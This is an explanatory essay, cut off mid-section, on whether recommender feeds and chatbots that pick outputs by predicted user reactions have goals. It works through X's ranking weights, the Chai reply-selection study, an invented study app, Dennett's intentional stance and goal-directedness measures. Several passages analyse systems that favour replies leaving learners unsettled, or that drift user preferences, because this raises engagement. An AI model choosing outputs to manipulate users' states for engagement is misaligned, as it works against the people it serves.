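# Do systems that choose outputs by predicting their effects on users have goals?

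## Systems that choose outputs by their predicted effect on the user

Many AI systems choose what to show or say to a person by predicting how that person will react. Recommender systems, the software behind social media feeds and video suggestions, rank items by the chance that a user will click, watch or share. Some chatbots draft several replies and send the one most likely to keep the conversation going. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes PUMA, a counselling dialogue system that estimates a client's hidden state and picks the conversational move with the best predicted consequences.

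People readily describe such systems in terms of goals, saying that a feed "wants" attention or that a chatbot "tries" to keep its user talking. Often this is shorthand for what the company wants, but sometimes the speaker means it of the software itself. Philosophers and engineers have long disagreed about when such descriptions are literally true of a machine, since even a thermostat acts to bring about a result. The disagreement is harder to dismiss for systems that model their users, because a prediction about a person determines what they output.

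### The parts of the design

The process starts with a set of candidate outputs. The best-documented large example is the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, because the company has published much of the code behind it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 release from the finished timeline back to its sources, and describes a first stage that gathers about 1,700 posts when a user opens the feed. A chatbot gets its candidates more simply, by having the same language model answer the same message several times with some randomness, so that each reply is different.

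The next part is the user predictor, a learned function that estimates how a candidate output will affect a user's behavior or state. X (2026), the documentation for a later version of X's code, lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying to, sharing and lingering on a post, and following or blocking its author. The model outputs a separate probability of each action for every post. The design isolates candidate posts from one another inside the model, so a post's probabilities do not depend on which other posts are in the batch.

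The score is the rule that turns these predictions into a single number. X uses a weighted sum,

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ,

where each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is the weight X gives that action. Likes and replies carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the weights from the 2023 release as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and note that the weights X published in August 2026 put a reply at only 5.0. They also draw a distinction that will matter a good deal later on. Estimating how users will react is a forecasting task, whereas deciding how much each reaction is worth is a judgment by the platform.

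That judgment can change which post ranks higher even when the predictions about the user stay the same. In an invented example, the predictor gives post A a 3% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, and gives post B a 1% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like. If a reply is worth 13.5 and a like is worth 0.5, A scores 0.455 and B scores 0.335, so A ranks higher. If the reply weight drops to 5.0 and the like weight stays the same, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.25, so B ranks higher.

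The selection step sends the output with the best score. A feed sorts its candidates by score and takes the top of the list, while a chatbot sends one reply and discards the rest. Real pipelines also apply filters and corrections, so this rule describes the core of such a system but doesn't account for every item the user sees. X's code, for example, drops posts the user has already seen and lowers the scores of posts by an author who appears repeatedly.

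A system is frozen if its operators leave the predictor and the selection rule unchanged after training, and retrained if they refit the predictor to new data about how users respond. Some designs fall in between. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps its large models fixed but adjusts a small set of numbers for each user after each message, according to whether the user's next message sounds satisfied. Those numbers then influence which of the user's stored preferences the chatbot is given when it replies.

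*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version of the whole design, tested on the chatbot platform Chai. For each user message, a language model wrote several replies, a smaller model estimated how likely the user was to continue the conversation after each one, and the system sent the reply with the highest estimate. The team gave one group of users this system and another group the same chatbot without the selection step. Selection lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. These figures are the company's own and are old by the standards of the field, but the same language model wrote the replies in both groups, so the difference came from the predictor and the selection step. The team also proposed alternately retraining the two models on new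 conversations, so that users' responses to the system would influence its later replies.

Developers can also use predicted effects on users to select outputs for training. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained models to predict signals such as whether a user writes again within ten minutes of a reply. They used two of these predictors, one for continuing and one for a thumbs-up, to choose which sampled replies went into the training data for the next version of the chatbot. The predictors therefore influenced how the chatbot tended to reply, but they did not rank its live replies. Meta went through 15 versions this way, relying mainly on ratings from trained annotators and using the predictors as a secondary signal. A chatbot trained this way may not have a goal in the same sense as one that ranks its replies before sending them, and some theories of goals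 treat the two very differently.

### Kinds of learning, and the horizon

Engineers usually build a user predictor by supervised learning, which means fitting a function to examples labeled with the correct answer. Irvine and colleagues took their labels from old conversations. In the simplest version, they labeled a chatbot message as engaging if the user replied to it and as not engaging otherwise. Training on these labels rewards the predictor for giving probabilities that match what users did, not for making users write more. The system favors replies that are predicted to keep users writing only when a selection step picks the reply with the highest probability.

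Two other kinds of learning deal with choices directly. In one, the bandit problem, an algorithm picks among options, observes the reward from each pick, and gradually learns which option gives the highest reward, on the assumption that its choices do not change later situations. That assumption is doubtful for recommenders. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a bandit recommender that treats each user's tastes as fixed when they actually drift towards whatever it recommends. In this model, algorithms that rely heavily on what has already been rewarded, and try few alternatives, can polarise users' preferences. This is a mathematical result, not a measurement on a real platform, but it shows that a system can push people in a consistent direction when no part of it represents the push.

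Reinforcement learning drops the bandit's assumption. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) describes its components for a recommender: a state (the user and the history of interaction so far), an action (the item recommended), a reward (the user's feedback) and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action. The algorithm searches for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that earns high reward over time. Such a policy can recommend an item that earns little immediate reward if the item moves the user into a state where later recommendations earn more.

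The horizon is the number of future user responses that count when the system chooses an output, or when engineers train it. In the simplest version of the Chai system, the horizon is one response. A longer horizon does not require reinforcement learning. In an early case, the chatbot in *Aiming to Know You Better Perhaps Makes Me a More Engaging Dialogue Partner* (2018) generated 100 candidate replies, simulated 10 conversations from each with a model standing in for the human, and chose the reply with the highest expected future score on a measure of how engaging the conversation was.

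### A study app with three replies

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example that is small enough to work through by hand. A learner using a study app is unsettled, perhaps confused by a topic and worried about an exam. The app can reassure the learner, explain the point, or tease, which here means leaving an interesting question hanging. Being settled or unsettled is a user state, a condition of the user that nobody observes directly, like mood, belief, preference or understanding. The app can record the learner's behaviour, which here is whether the learner writes another message.

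Suppose that the predictor is accurate and contains the following. After reassurance the learner is settled with probability 0.7, after an explanation with probability 0.5, and after a tease with probability 0.2. Settled learners write again with probability 0.4 and unsettled learners with probability 0.9. To get the chance of another message after reassurance, add up the two ways it can come about:

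0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.28 + 0.27 = 0.55.

The other two replies work the same way.

| Reply | Chance the learner is settled | Chance of another message |
|---|---|---|
| Reassure | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Explain | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Tease | 0.2 | 0.80 |

Which message the app sends depends on how it scores the predicted effects. The selection step sends the tease if the score is the chance of another message, and the reassurance if the score is the chance that the learner is settled. The first score is a behaviour-level objective, which is defined on what the user observably does, such as clicking, replying or rating. The second is a state-level objective, which is defined on the user state that an output is predicted to bring about. Both versions of the app contain the same predictor but treat the same learner in opposite ways, so the predictor alone does not determine what the system aims at, if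 it aims at anything.

Mixing the two scores does not produce a compromise in this example. Suppose settledness has a weight of λ and the next message a weight of 1 − λ. The chance of another message is 0.9 minus half the chance of being settled, so raising one always lowers the other at the same rate. The app therefore reassures whenever λ is above one third and teases whenever it is below. At exactly one third, all three replies score 0.60. The explanation, which looks like the moderate choice, never scores higher than both of the others. With different probabilities, it could score highest over some range of λ, but someone watching this app would see no sign that λ was changing until the behaviour suddenly changed.

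Researchers have built something close to this app. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for scoring candidate tutor remarks in mathematics. The score combines the predicted chance that the student's next answer will be correct with a language model's grade for teaching quality based on a rubric, weighted equally by default. The researchers used the scores to train a tutor, rather than to choose its remarks live. By the predictor's estimate, students would answer correctly 65% of the time after the trained tutor's remarks, compared with 45% after remarks by the human tutors in the data. No real students took part, and the same predictor had supplied the training signal, so the figure is better evidence that training raised the score than that students would learn more. The team included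 the rubric to discourage the tutor from oversimplifying its remarks to get correct answers, a concern that is also relevant to the study app.

Dean and Morgenstern give a more mathematical version of the same split. In their model, a user's preferences move towards content the user likes and away from content the user dislikes. They keep this model fixed and change only the reward, which determines whether the recommender shifts the user's preferences or keeps them near where they started. When the reward is how much the user likes the current item, the problem is almost trivial. The recommender can pick any item the user leans towards and recommend it repeatedly, and the user's preferences will move towards it. When the reward is how close the user's preferences stay to where they started, the recommender has to vary its items so that their influences roughly cancel out.

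### What the example leaves open

Saying that the message-maximising app "aims at" further messages is a goal attribution. It claims that the app is directed at some outcome and that this outcome is further messages. Either claim can be doubted. A sceptic can accept every number in the table and still deny that the app has a goal, since it only computes three numbers and sends the reply with the largest. Someone who thinks the app does have a goal must still decide what it is. Further messages are the obvious candidate because the score refers to them. But the app also reliably leaves learners unsettled, and an observer who saw only its replies could reasonably guess that this was its goal. On a real platform, outsiders may be unable to check the score. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's running system depends on models, services, lists or settings missing from the public code, and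 the parts that rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

The goal may belong to the company, with the software carrying it out as a letter carries out its writer's purpose. In Li and Gao's account, the platform decides what each reaction is worth, and Nie and colleagues state that their own goal is to improve user engagement. The learner also has a goal, presumably to understand the topic, which the app may help or hinder. An endpoint is a condition that would complete a goal if met. Passing the exam would be an endpoint for the learner, but "one more message" has no apparent endpoint because the app faces the same choice again after each message. Some people will feel that it doesn't count as a goal if nothing could complete it.

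These questions have practical consequences because attributing a goal to a system partly means predicting what it will do when conditions change. Suppose the app has teased learners for months, and then its users' habits change so that settled learners become the ones who write more. Someone who thinks the app aims to unsettle people would expect the teasing to continue. But if the score counts messages, the app will start to reassure learners once the operators retrain the predictor on the new data. Without retraining, it will keep teasing them and receive fewer messages as a result. A version that scores how settled learners are would have reassured them from the start and would continue to do so.

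## Goals as a useful way to predict a system

Saying that the study app aims to get more messages is partly a prediction about what it will do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made successful prediction the only test of whether a system has a goal. On his account, it has one if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well, and better than other descriptions do.

Dennett called this treatment the intentional stance. An observer who takes it assumes the system is rational, works out what it would believe and want in its situation, and expects it to do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs. The observer could instead predict from the laws of physics and the system's material makeup, which is the physical stance, or from what its makers built it to do, which is the design stance. In Philosophy Now, Dennett applied the intentional stance to a thermostat, which "wants" to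 maintain a certain temperature, and to a chess computer, which he found more interesting.

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that outsiders can only guess at. For an interpretationist, it is more like having style or talent. Dennett draws on both views. Observers choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, which means predicting behavior from beliefs and desires, but whether the predictions come true doesn't depend on that choice. He imagines a Martian who charts human affairs purely as physical movements, and an Earthling who predicts the same events from what people want and believe. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he argues that the Earthling's success would look inexplicable to anyone without the stance, because the patterns it picks out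 survive endless variation in the physical details. The Martian would miss these real patterns even if it got every physical detail right.

A chatbot that ranks its replies by how likely they are to keep the user talking shows this pattern. Its operators can swap the language model or retrain the predictor from different starting weights, which changes nearly every number inside the system. Anyone predicting its replies from the weights then has to start again, but an observer who expects the reply most likely to keep the user talking will still usually be right.

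The design stance is a stronger competitor here. "It sends the reply with the highest predicted chance of another message" is also short, and it stays true when the predictor is wrong. A defender of the intentional stance can respond by attributing a false belief. If users' habits change and a frozen study app keeps teasing them, the defender can say that the app still aims at messages but "believes" that teasing gets them. This response is legitimate, since people also act on outdated beliefs. But if an app sends the same reply every time and never updates, attributing a belief and a goal to it predicts nothing beyond what "it teases" already predicts.

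### The thermostat's three beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy took a similar view for engineering reasons. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) argues that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what people know about its state. Even people who have the machine's program may need to do this, because its current state may be hidden and a full simulation may be far too slow. McCarthy thought such ascriptions were most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure people understand poorly.

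Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces the philosopher John Searle's story of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: it's too hot, it's too cold, and it's just right. Searle told this as his favourite example of exaggerated claims about computers. His best-known argument against such claims is the Chinese room, in which a person who understands no Chinese produces convincing answers in it by following written rules for manipulating the characters. If that is possible, running the right program isn't enough for understanding. The corresponding objection about goals is that describing a machine as having goals can be useful to an observer even if the machine has none.

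McCarthy granted that nobody needs the concept of belief to understand a thermostat, and said he had chosen the example for that reason. It was the simplest in a series of cases, and the harder ones do need the concept. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, are more cautious. They study "as-if" agency, meaning that a system behaves as though it were an agent, and stay neutral on whether a true agent needs something more. That neutrality is no problem for an operator who wants to know what the study app will send next, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the app really has a goal. Dennett would tell them that once they can predict the app's behavior, there is no further fact to discover.

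### Comparing agents with devices

"Better than the alternatives" calls for a method of comparison. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built one from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The observer has two families of hypotheses about a system. A device hypothesis directly specifies which outputs follow which inputs. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal and predicts that the system will take the best action for it, apart from some rate of error. If the two families start out equally probable, then

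P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability that the agent family as a whole gave to the observed outputs, and M_d is the same for the device family.

Orseau and colleagues give informal examples that compare describing a system by its goal with describing it by its mechanism. Physics explains why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well by reacting to the current board without searching ahead. They consider it a strong case for the intentional stance because its mechanical description is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. By the same reasoning, a feed that only reacts to the current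 user could count as an agent.

They tested the method on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four balloons. Device hypotheses predicted its next move from its last move and the cell in front of it, while each agent hypothesis treated reaching one of the balloons as its goal. When the triangle ran in circles, the method strongly favored the device hypotheses. When it went straight to a balloon, the method favored the agent hypotheses by about 940 to 1. The method also favored them when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach at all. It classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, although an onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid them. But the agent hypotheses included only the four balloons as goals, so the experiment never compared the wall-following rule with a goal of avoiding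 walls.

When the same formulas are applied to the study app, the answer depends on which goals and devices the observer considers. Suppose the app teases 10 unsettled learners in a row, and the observer considers two goals, "another message" and "settled learner". The odds favour an agent by 3 to 1, and after 100 teases by more than 25 to 1. The odds grow because the device family spreads its probability over every possible mixture of the three replies. If the observer considers devices with one habitual reply and occasional slips, the odds stay near 1.5 to 1 however long the run lasts. Even then, they favour an agent only because the observer considered two goals and three habits.

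Varied situations therefore help more than repetitions of the same one. Suppose some learners write more when reassured, and the app reassures them and teases the rest. The device description then needs a separate entry for each kind of learner, while the goal description stays the same length.

### The maximum-entropy measure

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of classifying each system as an agent or a device. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how well one stated goal predicts a system's choices.

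The calculation starts from a causal model that contains the system's decision, the information available to it, and a utility U, which is a number attached to outcomes. For each average utility that the system could achieve, the method finds the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. These policies range from the worst possible to the best possible, so a system doesn't have to be competent to count as having a goal. MEG is the advantage that the best-fitting policy in this range has over a uniform guess when predicting the system's actual choices:

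MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, π* is a policy from the range, D is a decision, Pa_D is the information it depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is an average over what the system does, and the maximum is over all the policies π*. For a single choice, they have the form

π*(d) = exp(β·U(d)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′)),

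where U(d) is the expected utility of option d and the sum runs over all the options. When β is zero, the policy chooses at random. As β grows, it settles on the best option, and as β becomes very negative, it settles on the worst.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG for getting cheese is 0.19 nats. If it always goes towards the cheese, its MEG is the natural log of 2, or about 0.69 nats.

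In the study app, the chances of another message are 0.55 after reassurance, 0.65 after an explanation and 0.80 after a tease. Suppose the app always teases and the utility is "another message". At β = 10, the model policy gives the tease a probability of 0.77, and the expression being maximised is 0.83. At β = 30, they are 0.99 and 1.09. As β grows without limit, the probability approaches 1 and the expression approaches log 1 − log(1/3) = log 3, or about 1.10 nats. This is the maximum for a choice among three options, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy reaches the maximum whenever it is the unique best policy for the utility.

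They also prove that the unique worst policy reaches the maximum MEG. Under the utility "settled learner", the replies have values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, so teasing is the worst choice. A very negative β predicts that choice perfectly, and the app again gets log 3. In this example, the two utilities give the same MEG for every policy. This is because the chance measured by one utility falls at a fixed rate as the chance measured by the other rises, and rescaling a utility, even by a negative factor, does not change MEG.

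MacDermott and colleagues suggest a signed version of MEG for people who find this odd. It is negative if the system scores lower on the utility function than it would by choosing at random.

| What the app does | MEG for either utility | Signed, "another message" | Signed, "settled learner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always teases | 1.10 | +1.10 | −1.10 |
| Teases 80% of the time, splits the rest evenly | 0.43 | +0.43 | −0.43 |
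| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always explains | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Always reassures | 1.10 | −1.10 | +1.10 |

The signed version matches the ordinary judgment that the teasing app promotes messages but not settled learners. It still can't distinguish between the goals "another message" and "unsettled learner", because goals that fit the same choices get the same value.

The app that always explains is perfectly consistent, but its MEG is almost zero because explaining is neither the best nor the worst choice for either utility. If the app were aiming at understanding, which the model leaves out, these calculations would not detect it. The maximum MEG also doesn't depend on how much the choice matters. If the tease beat the other two replies by only a thousandth of a percentage point, an app that always teased would still have a MEG of log 3.

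Often nobody knows which utility to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that someone suspects of influencing users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. In such cases, their method can search a class of utilities for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The class needs limits, because any system that always responds the same way to a given input is maximally goal-directed towards producing the outputs it produces. For the app, a search over what happens to learners could therefore be informative, but a search over the text of its replies would not be.

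In a simulated grid with a cliff, they used this search on policies that were optimal for a goal region of one to four squares. MEG for the true goal fell from 37.8 for the smallest region to 18.9 for the largest, because more policies succeed at an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The search gave values between 32 and 36 for every region size. The policies for the larger regions headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted them better. An observer could likewise infer too narrow a goal for an engagement system if its operators reward any kind of reply but one kind is easiest to get.

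### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

MEG uses only a machine's choices. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) also examine the machine's internal states, asking whether an observer can consistently interpret them as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state of the world and has to infer it from signals.

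Their definition builds on earlier work by Virgo, Biehl and McGregor on machines that reason but do not act. It requires a way to assign each internal state a probability distribution over hidden conditions. When an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's distribution must match the result of updating the old one on that input by Bayes' rule. The machine's output must also be the best action for its current distribution, given some reward. In their worked example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability of a hidden condition. The machine changes its output when the number crosses 0.1188, the optimal switching point for a decision problem they specify.

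The beliefs need only be consistent, not true. The reward is also part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives it. A study app with no memory can pass this test, because an observer can read it as believing that every learner is new and unsettled and that earlier messages reveal nothing about them, and as choosing the best reply on that assumption. A system like PUMA, which keeps an estimate of a counselling client's hidden state, could easily fail even though it looks like a more natural candidate, because the definition requires exact Bayesian updating and a learned estimator usually only approximates it.

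McGregor and colleagues leave out internal states and consider only how a system responds to its inputs. In their framework, an interpretation is an imagined environment containing a success event, and it fits if the system maximises the chance that success happens at least once. They prove that every system has such an interpretation, and that every deterministic system has one on which its behaviour is the only optimal one. The observer constructs the latter by attributing to the system a belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would rule out success forever. The app that always teases is ideally rational on such an interpretation, whatever happens to its learners.

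Under their framework, a system that cares only about succeeding once, and cannot observe whether it has, should update its beliefs as if it has not succeeded yet. For example, a tutor that wants a learner to understand a point at least once would plan for the case where the learner is still confused, even if that case is unlikely, because nothing it does matters if the learner has already understood.

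McGregor and colleagues doubt that the construction making every system count as rational would ever help to explain a real agent, and they list the lack of any way to rank interpretations as a limitation. If every system can be interpreted as pursuing something, an interpretation is evidence of a goal only if it predicts better than its competitors, as Dennett requires.

### How much depends on the observer

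In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One problem they raise is that MEG is zero for every policy when a goal is out of reach. For example, if a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese. They point out that the zero doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is correct, but MacDermott and colleagues say themselves that MEG measures evidence, and that a lack of evidence is not a lack of goal-directedness. The same problem arises for the study app once the learner has closed it, since no reply can then get another message.

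Their granularity problem is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Likewise, the study app may aim at another message, another message today, or a long message. An experimenter can tell any two of these goals apart by finding a situation where they would lead to different replies. But there is always another variant to test, and MEG includes no method for choosing which ones to state.

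Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these models usually describe one agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. They imagine two mice that watch each other while looking for cheese, so that neither mouse's best move is defined without the other's decision rule. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Learners could create the same difficulty if they noticed the app's teasing and refused to write until it explained. The chance of another message after a tease would then depend on the app's whole policy, and the fixed numbers in the table would no longer describe the learners. Measured response rates are a reasonable substitute for a frozen app whose users have settled into stable habits. But they are a poor basis for predicting what would happen if the app changed its policy, and MEG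 relies on such predictions when it compares the app's choices with others.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that each of four conditions for agency depends on a prior choice by the observer. The conditions are that a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They call the observer's choices, taken together, a reference frame. For the study app, the observer can draw the boundary around the predictor alone, which only produces probabilities, or include the selection step, or also include the staff who retrain the predictor. Which part is the source of the replies depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model. Whether the app adapts depends on whether a fixed rule that treats different learners differently counts as adapting. The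 observer must also choose what counts as having a goal, since, as Abel and colleagues note, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.

They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames for later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary. That seems too strong, since they suggest that observers might select frames by predictive or explanatory power, and some frames are better than others by that standard.

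A measurement can depend on a frame and still be exact. A train's speed, for example, is exact once someone specifies what the train is moving relative to. Similarly, two observers who agree on the three replies, their probabilities and the utility "another message" must both calculate log 3 for the app that always teases. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this, since they say that such measures are not fundamentally misguided and ask researchers to state their assumptions openly. The remaining dispute is whether any of the stated goals is the app's own.

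The predictive account can narrow that down by comparing goals under changed conditions. If the learners' habits reverse, as in the earlier case, so that settled learners write again with probability 0.9 and unsettled ones with probability 0.4, teasing becomes the worst reply for getting messages and reassurance the best. The frozen app's signed MEG for messages changes from +log 3 to −log 3, while the unsigned measure stays at log 3. Once the retrained app switches to reassurance, its signed MEG returns to +log 3.

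"Another message" therefore predicts the retrained app's behavior both before and after the change, while "unsettled learner" does not. "Unsettled learner" predicts the frozen app's behavior in both periods, but so does the simpler description that the app always teases. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG applies only to the conditions in which it is measured, and suggest that deliberately changing those conditions might separate true goals from accidental ones. By that standard, the case for a goal of getting messages is much stronger for the retrained app than for the frozen one, even if the two had sent identical replies until the learners changed.

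## Goals as error correction: the comparison with a thermostat

The retrained study app corrects itself when learners stop responding as predicted. An older theory of goals is based on this kind of correction. It comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, which took shape in the 1940s. According to this theory, a system has a goal if information about its distance from a target guides its behaviour.

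Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) presented the idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* as part of a classification of behaviour based only on an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as heading for a final condition, in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. They admit that this is vague. Their more precise category, teleological behaviour, also requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal indicate how far off the object is and restrain movements that would overshoot.

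A torpedo that homes in on its target has a goal in this sense. A clock doesn't, because its movement has no final condition, even though its designer had a purpose in making it. A gun doesn't either, since it works just as well when fired at random.

### The thermostat, part by part

The thermostat is the standard example because its parts are easy to separate. A sensor measures the room temperature, say 17 degrees. The device compares this reading with its set point, which is fixed at 20 degrees. The error is 3 degrees, so the device switches on the heating. As the room warms, the sensor's reading rises, and the device switches the heating off when the error is gone. This process is a loop because the device's action changes the sensor's next reading.

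| Part | Thermostat | Study app |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Room temperature | Further messages, or whether the learner is settled |
| Sensor | Thermometer | A log of messages, or an estimate based on them |
| Target | A set point | Usually none, only the highest available score |
| Comparison | Reading against set point | One candidate reply against another |
| Action | Heating on or off | The best-scoring reply |
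| Loop | The new temperature reaches the sensor | Present only if the app uses what the learner does next |

An app that scores how settled learners are has to infer that state, whereas a thermostat can measure temperature. After a reassuring reply, the app's predictor estimates a 0.7 chance that the learner is settled. It also assumes that settled learners write again with probability 0.4 and unsettled learners with probability 0.9. If the learner writes again, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 0.28/0.55, or about 0.51. If the learner stays silent, the estimate rises to 0.42/0.45, or about 0.93. Silence therefore produces the higher estimate, though the learner may have given up in frustration. If the predictor is wrong about what silence means, more silence will make the estimate worse.

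A larger difference is that the app has no set point. Turning a thermostat from 20 to 22 degrees changes when the heating comes on, but the app would choose the same reply for any target of 1 or more, because the reply with the highest chance of another message is always the closest. If the target were 1, meaning certainty of another message, the tease, with its chance of 0.80, would leave the smallest error, 0.20, and it would still be the closest if the target were 2 or 100. An app with a working set point would not always maximise that chance. If its operators wanted learners to write again 65% of the time, it would send the explanation, whose predicted chance is 0.65.

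The thermostat also acts only after an error occurs, whereas the app acts on a forecast. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) calls these error-controlled and cause-controlled regulation, which engineers usually call feedback and feedforward. In the paper's example, a cow stands in a stream of ice-cold air. Its skin senses the cold, and its body produces more heat before its blood cools. A feedback mechanism in the brain responds if the blood temperature falls anyway. Conant and Ashby consider feedback inferior because it needs an error before it can act and so can never remove all variation, while feedforward could in principle be perfect.

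The 1943 theory allows for prediction, so acting on a forecast does not rule out the app having a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a cat that runs towards where a mouse will be, and Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to wartime work on a device that forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. But they classify prediction as a refinement of feedback. The cat keeps watching the mouse as it runs, whereas an app that sends a reply and ignores the result does nothing comparable.

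A thermostat's maker builds in the assumption that heating raises the temperature, while the app learns from data how its outputs affect its users. If users' habits then reverse and the app is no longer learning, it resembles a thermostat wired to an air conditioner, which cools a room that is already too cold.

Users also differ from rooms in having plans of their own. A learner who has decided to spend twenty minutes a night on the app corrects errors too, by putting the phone away when the time is up. The app and the learner then resemble a heater and an air conditioner set to different temperatures in the same room, each undoing the other's work. An observer who recorded only the steady twenty minutes could mistakenly conclude that the app, rather than the learner, was keeping study time constant.

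### One-shot, responsive and relearning systems

Whether the app counts as goal-directed on this account depends mostly on what it does with the learner's response.

A one-shot app picks the best-scoring reply and does not use what happens next. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a snake strikes at a frog too fast for any information from the frog to alter the strike. They class this as purposeful behaviour without feedback. They also suggest that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, which the snake gets by seeing the frog before it strikes. On that reading, a one-shot app that first reads the learner's message is purposeful, though not teleological. An app that sends everyone the same tease is more like the clock.

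A responsive app lets the learner's reaction influence its next reply, while its predictor stays fixed. Suppose it reassures the learner until its estimated probability that the learner is settled reaches 0.9, and then stops. It has a target, a comparison and a loop, so on the cybernetic account it is goal-directed, even though its sensor is poor. A responsive app that maximises the number of messages it gets is harder to classify. The learner's reactions may guide it as light from a target guides a torpedo, but it never calculates how far it is from a goal. Its operators could check how much this guidance matters by hiding each reaction from the app when it chooses the next reply. If it still got as many messages, it would in effect be a one-shot app used repeatedly.

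A relearning app also changes its predictor, which adds a loop with its own target. After the learners' habits reverse, the true chance that a learner writes back is 0.75 for reassurance, 0.65 for an explanation and 0.50 for a tease. The app starts with its old estimates of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. Suppose it has enough learners for chance to average out, and that every night it moves its estimate for the reply it has been sending a fifth of the way towards that day's actual rate. The estimate for the tease falls from 0.80 to 0.74, 0.69, 0.65 and 0.62. After the fourth night the explanation has the highest estimate, so the app switches to explanations. Learners write back 65% of the time, as predicted, so the app never changes again.

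By then the app has corrected every error it could detect, but reassurance would still get more messages. If the app also tries all three replies on a small share of learners each day, its estimate for reassurance rises to 0.67 in the same four nights, and the app switches directly from teasing to reassuring. Correcting forecasts leads to the best reply here only if the app also gathers evidence about the replies it isn't currently using most.

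This example counts against a definition in an article on agentic AI. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* holds that a system has a goal only to the extent that its operations keep predictions and outcomes in agreement. The app that settled on explaining meets that condition perfectly, as would a weather service that improved its forecasts without trying to change the weather.

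Relearning can also make behaviour unstable. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) models AI agents as parts of control loops and finds that adaptation makes the loop's dynamics change over time, while reasoning and tool use add delay. Rosenblueth and colleagues had earlier described a machine that overshoots a moving light, corrects too strongly, and swings more and more widely until it misses. An app that retrains on old data could likewise alternate between teasing and reassuring if learners tired of each approach before the next update. An observer might conclude that the app had no consistent goal, even though it was optimising the same score throughout.

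### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby's "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" presents a well-known theorem linking modelling to successful control. This link may make it seem that a system that models its users also regulates them, and so has a goal.

The theorem concerns three sets: the events S in the system under regulation, the regulator's responses R, and the outcomes Z. Each pair of an event and a response produces one outcome. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

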